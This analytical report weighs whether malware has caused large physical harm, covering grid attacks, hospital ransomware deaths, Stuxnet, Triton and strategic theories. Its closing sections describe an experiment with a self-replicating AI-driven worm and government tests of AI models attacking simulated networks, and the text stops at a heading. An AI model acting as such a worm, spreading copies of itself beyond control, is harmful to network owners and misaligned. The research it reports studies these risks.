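The hackers had reached the smaller plant's control network through a private mobile data network. CERT Polska knew of no earlier real attack that used this route. A configuration error, which turned out to be common in Poland, allowed any device on the private network to communicate with any other. The case weakens SE Gyges's argument that essential equipment is mostly safe because it has no internet connection, since intruders can also get in through a private network.

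Help Net Security reports that the activity in Poland resembles that of a Russia-linked group known as Berserk Bear and Dragonfly, among other names. Dragos had described an earlier campaign, also called Dragonfly, as espionage that caused no physical disruption. If the attribution is right, a group known for studying industrial sites has moved to sabotaging them.

### Caracas in January 2026

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, during the US military operation that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Many reports described the blackout as a precise cyberattack, but officials have publicly confirmed much less.

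President Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command and Space Command had helped prepare the way by "layering different effects", according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). Latin Times reports that a spokeswoman for Cyber Command said it was proud to support the operation. These statements show that Cyber Command took part, but none of the three said that it cut the power.

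*Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026) cites unnamed officials who said that a cyberattack had turned off the power and that the military could also allow it to be turned back on. *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) reports that, by this account, most residents were without electricity for only a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where US forces captured Maduro had none for three days.

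Physical damage is also a simpler explanation for at least some of the blackout. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of bullet holes, leaking oil and wrecked equipment at at least three substations. Specialists who studied the images concluded that this damage could have caused the outages without any hacking. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said her team in the country had seen no widespread blackout and that the affected areas were without power for a couple of hours.

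The two causes are compatible. Mark Montgomery, a retired US rear admiral, suggested that hackers might have cut the power first to help missiles get through, and that the missiles then did the lasting damage. Open breakers could explain an outage of a few minutes, and destroyed equipment could explain one of three days. But neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyberattack on the grid when CyberScoop published its article, and the unnamed officials had provided no technical evidence. *Layered Ambiguity*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, also finds it fundamentally unclear what the cyber part of the operation achieved.

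The Caracas case is therefore possible evidence that a military can cause a brief blackout by hacking, which the Ukrainian cases had already shown. If the power went off and came back on as planned, the case would add an unusual example of attackers keeping control of the effects. So far that claim comes only from anonymous officials on the side that carried out the operation.

### Preparation and manual recovery

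The hackers needed months to prepare these attacks. In Ukraine, they may have had access to the distribution companies for six months or more before the 2015 blackout. In 2022, they were inside the victim's network from at least June until October. Montgomery thinks finding cyber targets in Caracas probably took months, even though he considers the Venezuelan grid an easy target.

Grids vary so much that hackers have to learn what is connected to what before they can cut off power predictably. Dragos points out that two substations owned by the same company may be almost entirely different. None of the grid attacks relied on a worm, and a program that spread as indiscriminately as NotPetya could not easily have operated the equipment at each new site. But preparation may be getting quicker. Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm developed the industrial part of the October 2022 attack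 in as little as two months, and they think it could quickly do the same for other makes of control system.

The outages were short mostly because people could reverse them. In 2015 and 2016, crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which the hackers could not prevent, while the control-room computers were still unusable. Staff at the smaller Polish plant also limited the outage by responding quickly.

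The 2015 attack cut power to 225,000 customers. If all of them had been without it for six hours, the total would be about 56,000 customer-days, but many got their electricity back sooner. GovAI's scenario for $100 billion of damage is about 12,000 times larger, or about 5,000 times larger if each customer represents two or three people. E-ISAC and SANS rated the attack's effect on the power system as low, though it was serious for the companies involved.

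Manual recovery works less well as an attack grows. One of the Ukrainian companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours. Suppose that its crews reconnected them at a steady rate of ten an hour. If *n* is the number of substations that lose power and *r* is the number that crews reconnect per hour, the total time without power, added up over all the substations, is

n² / 2r

For 30 substations the total is 45 substation-hours. For 300 substations and the same crews it is 4,500, a hundred times as much, because ten times as many substations are out for ten times as long on average. This assumes that the number of crews limits the recovery and that nobody lends the company more. An attack on ten companies, each with its own crews, would do only ten times as much harm as an attack on one.

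Hackers could also hinder the recovery by damaging equipment, as Slowik thinks they tried to do in 2016, or by opening the breakers again after crews have closed them. A grid that relies more on automation, and whose staff have little practice switching by hand, might take longer to restore. E-ISAC and SANS found that the hackers' methods would work on grids in other countries, but that the effects might differ.

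### A blackout lasting weeks

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical blackout that crews could not fix within hours. Malware damages or destroys 50 generators in the eastern United States, with a combined capacity of 18,000 megawatts, and the grid collapses because it loses so much supply at once.

In the report's three versions of the scenario, the total cost to the US economy ranges from $243 billion to just over $1 trillion. In the middle version, it takes up to three days to restore half of the power and 21 days to restore 90%. Businesses and households lose $130 billion directly, and the total reaches $544 billion when wider economic effects over five years are included.

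The losses depend on the demanding assumption that attackers can get into the controls of many power stations unnoticed and then physically damage generators at about the same time. No known cyberattack has destroyed even one generator on a working grid, although engineers wrecked one in the Aurora test of 2007. Specialists reviewed the scenario for plausibility, but Lloyd's and Cambridge withheld most of the technical details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot easily judge how hard the attack would be.

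A later threat model of how AI would change such attacks treats the Lloyd's loss figures as a plausible starting point but casts much more doubt on the attack itself. Its author, who wrote it during a two-week research sprint and calls the conclusions tentative, thinks such an attack might have to hit about 400 generators and would have to happen when demand was high and spare capacity was low. Even then, operators might be able to restore supply within a day using reserves and undamaged equipment.

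The threat model suggests that a longer blackout would probably depend on fear as well as damage. Operators who did not understand the attack, or thought the hackers were still in the system, might be unwilling to reconnect working equipment. Crews can restore a grid by hand only if their managers are confident it is safe. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline kept its fuel pipeline in the United States shut for six days, although the ransomware had affected only the company's office computers.

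The author guesses that an attack causing at least $100 billion of damage has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening in a given year. At $100 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million to $1 billion a year. The top of that range is similar to the average annual cost of destructive worms since 2009. There is no record of comparable attacks to check the guess against.

AI was expected to help hackers learn unfamiliar skills, find flaws and move through networks faster. At the time, AI models were of limited use against grids because their training data included little detail about the equipment, which manufacturers and utilities tend to keep private, though a well-funded state could buy the equipment and train a model on it. It was also unclear whether an AI could stay hidden for months in an actively defended network.

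The assessment of AI is now out of date. It concerned models such as OpenAI's o1, an early version of which solved only 2.5% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. By 2026, some of the models Frenos tested could usually plan a complete attack on an industrial site. The difficulties posed by the grid itself have changed much less. A better hacker still has to deal with spare capacity, other protective devices and crews who can close breakers by hand.

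AI could make the most difference by increasing the number of sites that hackers can prepare to attack at once. GovAI found that this number was a main limit on the damage they could do, and Ukrainian crews restored power quickly in 2015 partly because they had only dozens of substations to reconnect. If AI agents did the months of preparation for hundreds of substations in parallel, hackers could cause a much longer blackout without destroying any transformers. They would still have to remain undetected at all those sites until the day of the attack. In the Polish attack, security software blocked the wiper at only one site, the large heating plant.

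## Deaths, injuries and damage in the record as a whole

Malware has broken machines and has probably contributed to deaths. But no known program is a clear example of the fourth premise, that one program can damage physical things, escape its author's control and do large harm. Stuxnet broke centrifuges but didn't cause large financial losses, while the losses from NotPetya reached about $10 billion even though it broke no machinery. If such a program exists, hospitals are a likely place to find it, because malware can harm patients there just by stopping the computers that staff rely on.

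### Deaths linked to hospital attacks

In September 2020, a ransomware attack froze servers at Düsseldorf's University Hospital. An ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, to another hospital, and she died. DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported that authorities were investigating a suspected negligent homicide. Other outlets called hers the first known death from a cyberattack.

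After an investigation, Cologne's chief public prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that her illness was the sole cause of her death and that the delay was "of no relevance to the final outcome", according to Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*. Microsoft still cited the death in a blog post in November 2020. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the news reports in its introduction without the prosecutor's conclusion.

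A lawsuit in Alabama concerned a baby born in 2019 during a ransomware attack on Springhill Medical Center. The mother, Teiranni Kidd, alleged that staff missed signs of distress because the attack cut off the fetal monitor readings at the nurses' station. The hospital denied wrongdoing, and its chief executive said staff had judged it safe to keep treating patients (Advisory Board, 2021). Straw and colleagues mention a settlement in the first lawsuit to link a cyberattack to an infant's death. This was probably the Springhill case, and if so, no court ruled on whether the attack caused the death.

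The best-supported link between a cyber incident and an individual death comes from the attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, on 3 June 2024. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). King's College Hospital's managers later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* quotes them as saying that several factors contributed, including "a long wait for a blood test result". Their statement doesn't establish that the patient would otherwise have lived, but it comes from the hospital itself. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from the attack.

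### What mortality studies can detect

Counting individual cases probably underestimates the deaths from cyberattacks. A patient who dies after a long wait usually had a serious illness that could explain the death, so nobody may think to blame the attack. Researchers can instead compare deaths during an attack with the number normally expected.

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, examined deaths in England's public hospitals. They counted 310 deaths in emergency departments in the week of the attack, compared with 360 the week before and 303 the week after. After adjusting for factors such as the day of the week, they estimated about 11 fewer deaths than expected (95% confidence interval from 48 fewer to 27 more) and found no significant effect on mortality.

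The study could easily have missed a small effect. It also compared infected trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) with uninfected ones and found no difference in daily deaths, with a margin of error of 0.1 per trust. The average trust had only 0.3 emergency department deaths a day, so a rise of about a third would have fallen within that margin. The count left out patients who died on a ward, at home or months later. Hospitals cancelled at least 139 urgent appointments for people with suspected cancer, and any harm from those delays would have taken much longer to appear. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

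*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* points the other way. It found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher in 2017. A score of 100 on such an index normally means that as many patients died as expected, so seven points is roughly 7% more deaths. The attack could hardly have caused this difference. Seven per cent of a year's deaths is nearly four weeks' worth, and the worst disruption lasted about a week, so deaths that week would have had to reach almost five times the usual number. Hospitals with out-of-date computers probably had other problems that raised their mortality.

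Ransomware that criminals aim at a particular hospital can cause a longer outage. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in a 2023 working paper that from 2016 to 2021 such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. About three in 100 Medicare hospital patients normally die during their stay, and the economists found that this rose to about four in 100 for those already in hospital when an attack began.

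Over the same years, ransomware hit 163 of the 4,531 general hospitals counted in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. If the estimated deaths occurred at those hospitals, there was about one death for every two to four hospitals attacked. At that rate, WannaCry would have caused about nine to 14 deaths at the 34 English trusts it infected. The comparison is rough, because a trust may run several hospitals and WannaCry's disruption was relatively short. But it suggests that WannaCry could have contributed to some deaths that Ghafur and colleagues were unable to detect.

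Even that calculation leaves out patients at other hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack to disruption at neighbouring hospitals, and notes that little earlier research had measured harm to patients.

Straw and colleagues have since reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries and searched patient forums on Reddit. They list 316 "patient-level harms", 184 of them from Reddit posts. The list includes disruptions that clinicians on the team judged to be a risk to safety, so the total is not a count of injured patients.

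Malware has probably contributed to dozens of deaths, by delaying or disrupting medical care rather than by taking control of a machine. Most of the evidence concerns separate attacks on individual organisations, so the total is a poor measure of the harm one program can do.

### A steel mill and a petrochemical plant

In 2014, Germany's federal information security office, the BSI, reported that hackers had attacked a steel mill. They had used deceptive emails to enter its office network and had moved from there into its production network. So many control components failed that staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the BSI described the resulting damage as massive.

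The BSI's official account is only a few lines long and does not name the mill or the malware. No outside investigator has publicly confirmed it. It is unclear whether the hackers meant to damage the furnace or did so by interfering with systems they did not understand. The mill is probably the second known place, after Natanz, where hackers seriously damaged production machinery.

Triton, discovered in 2017, was malware for the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the plant, and shut it down if the pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Triton allowed hackers to change the controllers' instructions. But the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, which led investigators to the malware. Nobody was hurt, and there was no known damage to equipment. The US government later blamed a Russian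 state research institute.

The known physical harm from Triton was an interruption, the mildest grade. Triton attracted attention because the hackers could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas if they had disabled the safety controllers and then created dangerous conditions in the plant. Whether they planned to do so is unknown.

### Disputed cases

Some of the most dramatic stories of physical damage have poor support.

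- **Siberian pipeline, 1982.** Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had let the Soviet Union steal sabotaged control software, which caused an enormous explosion on a gas pipeline. Nobody has produced independent evidence of the explosion he described. A retired KGB officer recalled only a smaller accident and blamed it on poor construction.
- **Turkish pipeline, 2008.** Bloomberg reported in 2014 that hackers had got in through security cameras, switched off alarms and raised the pressure until an oil pipeline exploded. Kurdish militants had claimed responsibility at the time, and later reporting by the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* contradicted the account of the hack.
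- **Oldsmar, 2021.** A Florida sheriff said that an intruder had briefly set a town's water treatment plant to add about 100 times the normal amount of lye, a caustic chemical. An operator reversed the change before it could affect the water. The former city manager said in 2023 that an employee had probably made a mistake, and the FBI could not confirm that there had been an intrusion.

None of these three stories is supported well enough to count as a case of damage by software, though some versions of them could still be true. The CIA may well have supplied faulty technology to the Soviet Union, for example, without causing that explosion.

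Doubtful cases can still appear in arguments about AI. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, lists four attacks in an article about how AI could help hackers disable critical infrastructure. In one, it says, ransomware forced a German hospital to turn away emergency patients, and one of them died because of the delay. The article discusses AI models released in autumn 2025, almost five years after the prosecutor rejected this explanation of the death.

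Other claims in the article are wrong or misleading. It says Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid "damaged equipment, causing blackouts", but the hackers cut the power by opening breakers that still worked. It says the attack on Colonial Pipeline hit the company's computerised equipment and forced it to close the pipeline, but the ransomware affected only office computers, and the company chose to stop the fuel. It also says Stuxnet and NotPetya began by exploiting open-source software, but the best-known flaws they used were in Microsoft Windows.

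The mistakes about the hospital and the grid both make the physical harm seem worse than it was. They do not undermine BlueDot's main argument that such attacks have been slow and difficult and that AI could make them easier. BlueDot could support its point about hospitals better by replacing the Düsseldorf example with the Synnovis attack and saying that it contributed to a death.

### The main incidents compared

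The table below leaves out the disputed cases and counts losses as large if they exceeded $1 billion.

| Incident | Spread by itself | Escaped its author's control | Damaged equipment or people | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Slammer, 2003 | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Yes | Partly: its developers could not recall it but had limited its targets | Yes: probably about 1,000 centrifuges | None known |
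| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: a blast furnace | None known |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | No | No | Slightly: signal converters | No |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | No | No | Probably attempted | No |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Mostly: anyone could use its kill switch | Not shown | Probably |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Triton, 2017 | No | No | No | None known |
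| Synnovis, 2024 | Not known to | Not known to | Contributed to a death | None known |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | No | No | Slightly: site controllers | None known |

No incident in the table has all four properties. NotPetya comes closest with three, and WannaCry has nearly as many. Stuxnet did not cause large losses and escaped only in part. The programs that caused the largest losses attacked ordinary computers, while the clear cases of damage to production machinery involved particular industrial sites.

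The row for WannaCry could change. If WannaCry contributed to even one death in England, it arguably had all four properties. That would satisfy the fourth premise as worded, but it would add little support for the conclusion that software alone could cause *large-scale* physical harm. WannaCry's large losses would still be financial, and the physical harm might be a few deaths. To support the conclusion, a program would need to both spread out of control and do a great deal of physical harm.

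Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, quotes a similar observation from a 2013 book of his. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who had worked on cyber policy in the White House, wrote that no incident had been "both widespread and persistent". NotPetya comes closest to being an exception, since it permanently destroyed data in dozens of countries, but companies such as Maersk were working again within weeks.

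### Why nobody has done everything at once

Researchers explain the missing combination in several ways, and their explanations lead to different expectations about future attacks.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Speed, intensity and control trade off | Attacks that gain one of these tend to lose the others, even with skilled attackers |
| Cyberattacks have little strategic value | States rarely rely on them for serious harm and mostly use them to support other operations |
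| States hold back | Attacks become much worse when a government has less to lose |
| Attackers and victims keep secrets | More cases of serious damage come to light later |
| The world has been lucky | Attackers who keep trying eventually succeed |

The trade-off is the most developed of these. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer calls it a trilemma because an attacker has to balance three things. *Speed* is how soon an operation takes effect after work on it starts. *Intensity* combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. *Control* is the attacker's power over the systems and over the effects produced through them.

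The trade-off between speed, intensity and control arises because hackers have to use somebody else's system without being noticed. They need time to learn how it works, and if they hurry they make mistakes. Each additional target gives somebody another chance to discover them. Even a system they have entered may respond in ways they didn't expect. Maschmeyer says that an operation with high speed, intensity and control would count against the theory, as would an attacker who improved all three at once.

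He tested the theory on five operations in Ukraine, four of them by Sandworm, the Russian group behind the blackouts.

| Operation | Development time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed for up to 20 hours, but backups restored them before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | A blackout of up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | A blackout of 75 minutes |
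| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Very large losses, including in Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Brief disruption at about 200 targets |

NotPetya fits the theory well. Sandworm prepared it quickly and it did enormous damage, but it escaped their control. Maschmeyer cites an analyst at the security company ESET who found that the attackers had underestimated how well it would spread. BadRabbit used much of the same code, but users had to install it by accepting a fake update, and it achieved very little.

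The other comparisons are less convincing. Maschmeyer measures the 2016 attack from May 2014, when Sandworm sent its first emails to the power companies. Measured from the 2015 blackout, the new attack took 12 months, less time than the 2015 attack. He also rates its intensity by what it might have done, since the actual blackout was shorter than the one in 2015. BadRabbit is a doubtful example of better control, because 65% of its victims were in Russia. Sandworm also seems to have started work on BadRabbit before NotPetya, so the longer development time may have had other causes.

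Maschmeyer wrote in 2021 that Sandworm had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine and returned to espionage, but it attacked the grid again in October 2022. Mandiant's analysts estimated that Sandworm had developed the industrial part of that attack in as little as two months, so it had probably become faster. They did not disclose how long the blackout lasted, which makes it hard to tell whether Sandworm gave up intensity for speed. The attack suggests that experience can shorten preparation, but it doesn't refute the trilemma, which also allows for growing skill.

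Healey agrees that the trade-off is real but doubts that it is unique to hacking, since bomber commanders in the Second World War faced a similar one. He adds secrecy as a fourth factor to balance. Stuxnet's developers sacrificed speed to stay hidden, while Chinese hackers who attacked more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers hardly tried to hide. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

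The trilemma limits what attackers can achieve more than it limits victims' losses. Of the five operations, only NotPetya measurably weakened Ukraine, and it was the one that went out of control. The sanctions and criminal charges that followed reduced its value to Russia but did not help the companies that had lost their data. Bahrami and colleagues think that automation with AI will remove these limits, while Maschmeyer argues in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that it makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective.

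### Strategic value and restraint

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose, and that no known cyberattack met all three conditions. He classed the attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. But his conditions define war, so even a worm that killed thousands of people by accident would not meet them.

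Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* makes the more testable argument that the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary, so a state gains little unless it uses force while the other side is recovering. This implies that serious attacks will mostly accompany military operations, and that strong states will benefit more than weak ones. Lindsay reached a similar conclusion about strong states from Stuxnet.

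Gartzke predicted that states would use cyber operations alongside military force, while Maschmeyer predicted that they would mostly use them separately from war. Neither prediction holds for every case. Russian missiles struck on the day of the October 2022 blackout, and US forces were in Caracas when the lights went out there, although hackers may not have caused that outage. But Maschmeyer found no link between the 2015 and 2016 blackouts and Russia's military or diplomatic moves.

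Healey thinks states may have achieved little with cyberattacks because they chose not to risk more. His example of what they might do is Nitro Zeus, a US plan to disrupt Iran's air defences before a larger attack. The Cato Institute similarly says that US operations against North Korea's missile tests demonstrated a capability without causing escalation, though they failed to stop the weapons programme. If restraint were the main reason attacks have done little harm, they should have become much worse once a state was fighting a major war.

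Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the best test so far of whether difficulty or restraint has limited the harm from cyberattacks. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities, so it had little obvious reason to spare the country's computers. But Bahrami and colleagues report that its opening cyberattacks were limited in scale, that Ukraine recovered quickly and that later attacks had little effect. This suggests that difficulty mattered more, at least in Ukraine. The invasion is weaker evidence about attacks on the United States or its allies, because Russia would still have feared retaliation from them. Russia may also have found missiles simpler to use than cyberattacks.

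### Secrecy and luck

Secrecy could hide some important cases. Fast16 went unexplained for about 20 years, and the public still does not know which German steel mill hackers damaged. Other companies may have blamed similar damage on poor maintenance, so the table probably omits some cases of broken equipment. However, a program that both spread across the world and did great physical harm would be very hard to hide, because thousands of victims would notice. Secrecy therefore cannot explain why no row has all four properties.

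Luck played a part in limiting the harm. A researcher found WannaCry's kill switch on the first day, and the controllers that Triton targeted shut the plant down safely. Maschmeyer reports that Industroyer's relay tool failed in 2016 because the hackers hadn't noticed that a communication format reversed the order of network addresses.

The record is too short to say how much luck was involved. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is

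(1 − p)ⁿ

If Industroyer's relay tool, Triton and the failed attack on the Ukrainian grid in April 2022 were three such attempts, their failure does not show that success is very unlikely. Three attempts with a 30% chance of success each would all fail about a third of the time, and even with a 50% chance each, they would all fail one time in eight.

The kill switch that limited WannaCry's damage was optional, so that piece of luck had little to do with the difficulty of the attack. By contrast, Industroyer and Triton failed when hackers tried to manipulate unfamiliar protection equipment, which is where the trilemma predicts mistakes. Better preparation might have prevented those mistakes, but it would have taken longer or limited the number of sites.

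### Similar computers and different machines

A simpler explanation for much of the pattern may be that ordinary computers are more alike than industrial sites. A worm that can erase one computer can therefore erase millions, while a program that can break a centrifuge usually cannot break a turbine. Healey cites a 2003 security industry report that attributed the rapid spread of worms to flaws shared by nearly all computers.

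If this explanation is right, the combination should become easier as machines become more alike. Healey expects insecure internet-connected devices to let attackers disrupt large industrial objects as well as computers. Maschmeyer accepts that such devices could make attacks more intense but thinks attackers would still struggle to control the effects.

The Polish attack of December 2025 gives some support to each of them. Weak factory settings helped the hackers disable controllers at some 30 wind and solar farms in one day, but the farms kept generating electricity.

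## What carries over from malware to an autonomous AI

If malware rarely breaks machinery on a large scale because industrial sites differ so much, a program that could work out how each site operates would remove that obstacle. Earlier malware could not do this because people had to write its instructions before release, for specific equipment. An AI agent chooses its actions after it reaches a site. The fifth premise, that an autonomous AI could do all this harm without human help, therefore depends largely on whether an agent could replace the people who studied the targets and prepared the attacks.

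Agents differ from earlier malware in six relevant ways, and one of the differences makes them less dangerous.

| Property | Earlier malware | AI agent | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Follows steps that somebody wrote in advance | Chooses steps to suit each machine | Greater |
| Size and computing needs | Small, and runs on any computer it can infect | Needs a large model and specialised chips | Smaller |
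| Dependence on one flaw | Stops spreading once owners repair the few flaws it uses | Can look for another way in | Greater |
| Knowledge of the target | People gather it beforehand | Can gather some of it during the attack | Greater, though less so for machinery |
| Mistakes | Repeats them | Can notice some and try again | Greater on computers, uncertain on machinery |
| Whose goal it serves | Its author's, as written into the code | A user's, but with steps the user may not have wanted | Greater, because it is harder to predict |

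### An AI-driven worm on a test network

The most direct evidence on how an adaptive worm would spread comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which Guan, Blanchard and colleagues published in June 2026, before peer review was complete. They released a worm that used a language model to decide how to attack each machine. The test network was isolated and had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were known flaws in particular software, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were general lapses such as default passwords.

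The model dated from 2025, was free to download and could run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most AI models need. The researchers gave it no extra training and no information about the network. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting the worm on one machine and leaving it alone for seven days.

| Result | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
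| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 of 33 (70%) |
| Machines running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 of 33 (62%) |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 (the maximum, seven, occurred in two runs) |

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the number of machines the worm controlled divided by the number of weaknesses it identified.

Individual attacks often failed. In 954 attempts across all the runs, the worm found the right weakness 785 times, took full control 346 times (36%) and copied itself 306 times. The paper's figure of 44% for control excludes attempts in which the worm never found the weakness. When it found the weakness but could not exploit it, the usual reason was faulty attack code. The worm did well overall because other copies kept attacking the machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over.

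It was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of the network, whereas WannaCry spread around the world within hours. The number of infected machines at first grew roughly linearly, without the rapid doubling seen with Code Red, and each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Defenders would have had days to respond, although faster chips and more efficient models would shorten that time.

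The worm's most worrying results were on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about the flaws during the attack, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. It didn't discover the flaws itself, and for two of them it could read instructions that somebody else had published. But a worm of this kind could leave owners only days to install a patch, compared with the two months they had before WannaCry.

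Defenders stopped the Morris worm by repairing a few flaws. They would have to repair every weakness an adaptive worm could find, or isolate the worm. Such a worm might also spread despite the shortage of elite exploits, because it would not need one flaw that millions of computers share.

A model that could find new flaws would be even more dangerous. One way a model can reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, as OpenAI defines it, is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and in September it announced that the model had.

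Several conditions made it easier for the worm to spread in the test than on a real network. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine. There was no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall, and nobody tried to stop the worm. The researchers also supplied ready-made tools for copying it.

Guan and colleagues also gave the worm computing power from the start, through a shared pool of GPUs that stood for machines it had already captured elsewhere. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to set up the model on a newly captured machine with its own GPU. On the other hand, the researchers used a fairly weak model and left out features that would have hidden the worm.

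The need for GPUs is a weakness that earlier worms did not have. Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having one, and a copy on any other machine had to send its queries to a GPU elsewhere. Guan and colleagues stress that shutting down one machine would not stop the worm, because the copies could switch to another GPU. But if defenders disconnected every GPU the worm was using, the remaining copies would have no model to direct them, whereas the Morris worm could keep running on any machine it had infected.

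The experiment is no evidence about physical damage, since the worm carried no destructive payload and the machines were virtual.

### Simulated attacks on offices and industrial controls

Stuxnet's developers needed people who understood centrifuges as well as people who could break into computers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has run exercises relevant to both kinds of expertise, in which a model attacks a simulated network without human guidance.

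| Exercise | What it simulates | Model | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | An attack on a well-defended company network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts | December 2026 |

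In April 2026, the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower exercise, although AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI reported the first successes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, after receiving a newer version of Mythos Preview.

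Cooling Tower is better evidence for the fifth premise than the Frenos tests because the model in AISI's exercise had to carry out the steps, while the models in the Frenos tests only wrote plans. It is reasonable to conclude that AI can now supply some of the expertise that an industrial attack needs. But the network was small and undefended, the exercise began after the attacker had got in, and a simulation contains only the physical behaviour that its designers included. The result also predates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it may understate what the newest models can do.

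AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, under a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the length of tasks that models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI says its tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

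AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. The exercise simulates a company doing sensitive research, and the attacker must take control of the research network. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

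The attackers had some advantages here too. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of the protections built into Windows. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models start closer to their goal than AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest AI models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But he said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

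Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but it is relevant to physical attacks because hackers have often reached such equipment through an office network, as they did at the German steel mill and the Ukrainian power companies. AI now seems able to do much of the work of getting through an office network. The evidence that it could carry out the rest of an attack is limited to three successful runs in an undefended simulation.

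### Mistakes and goals

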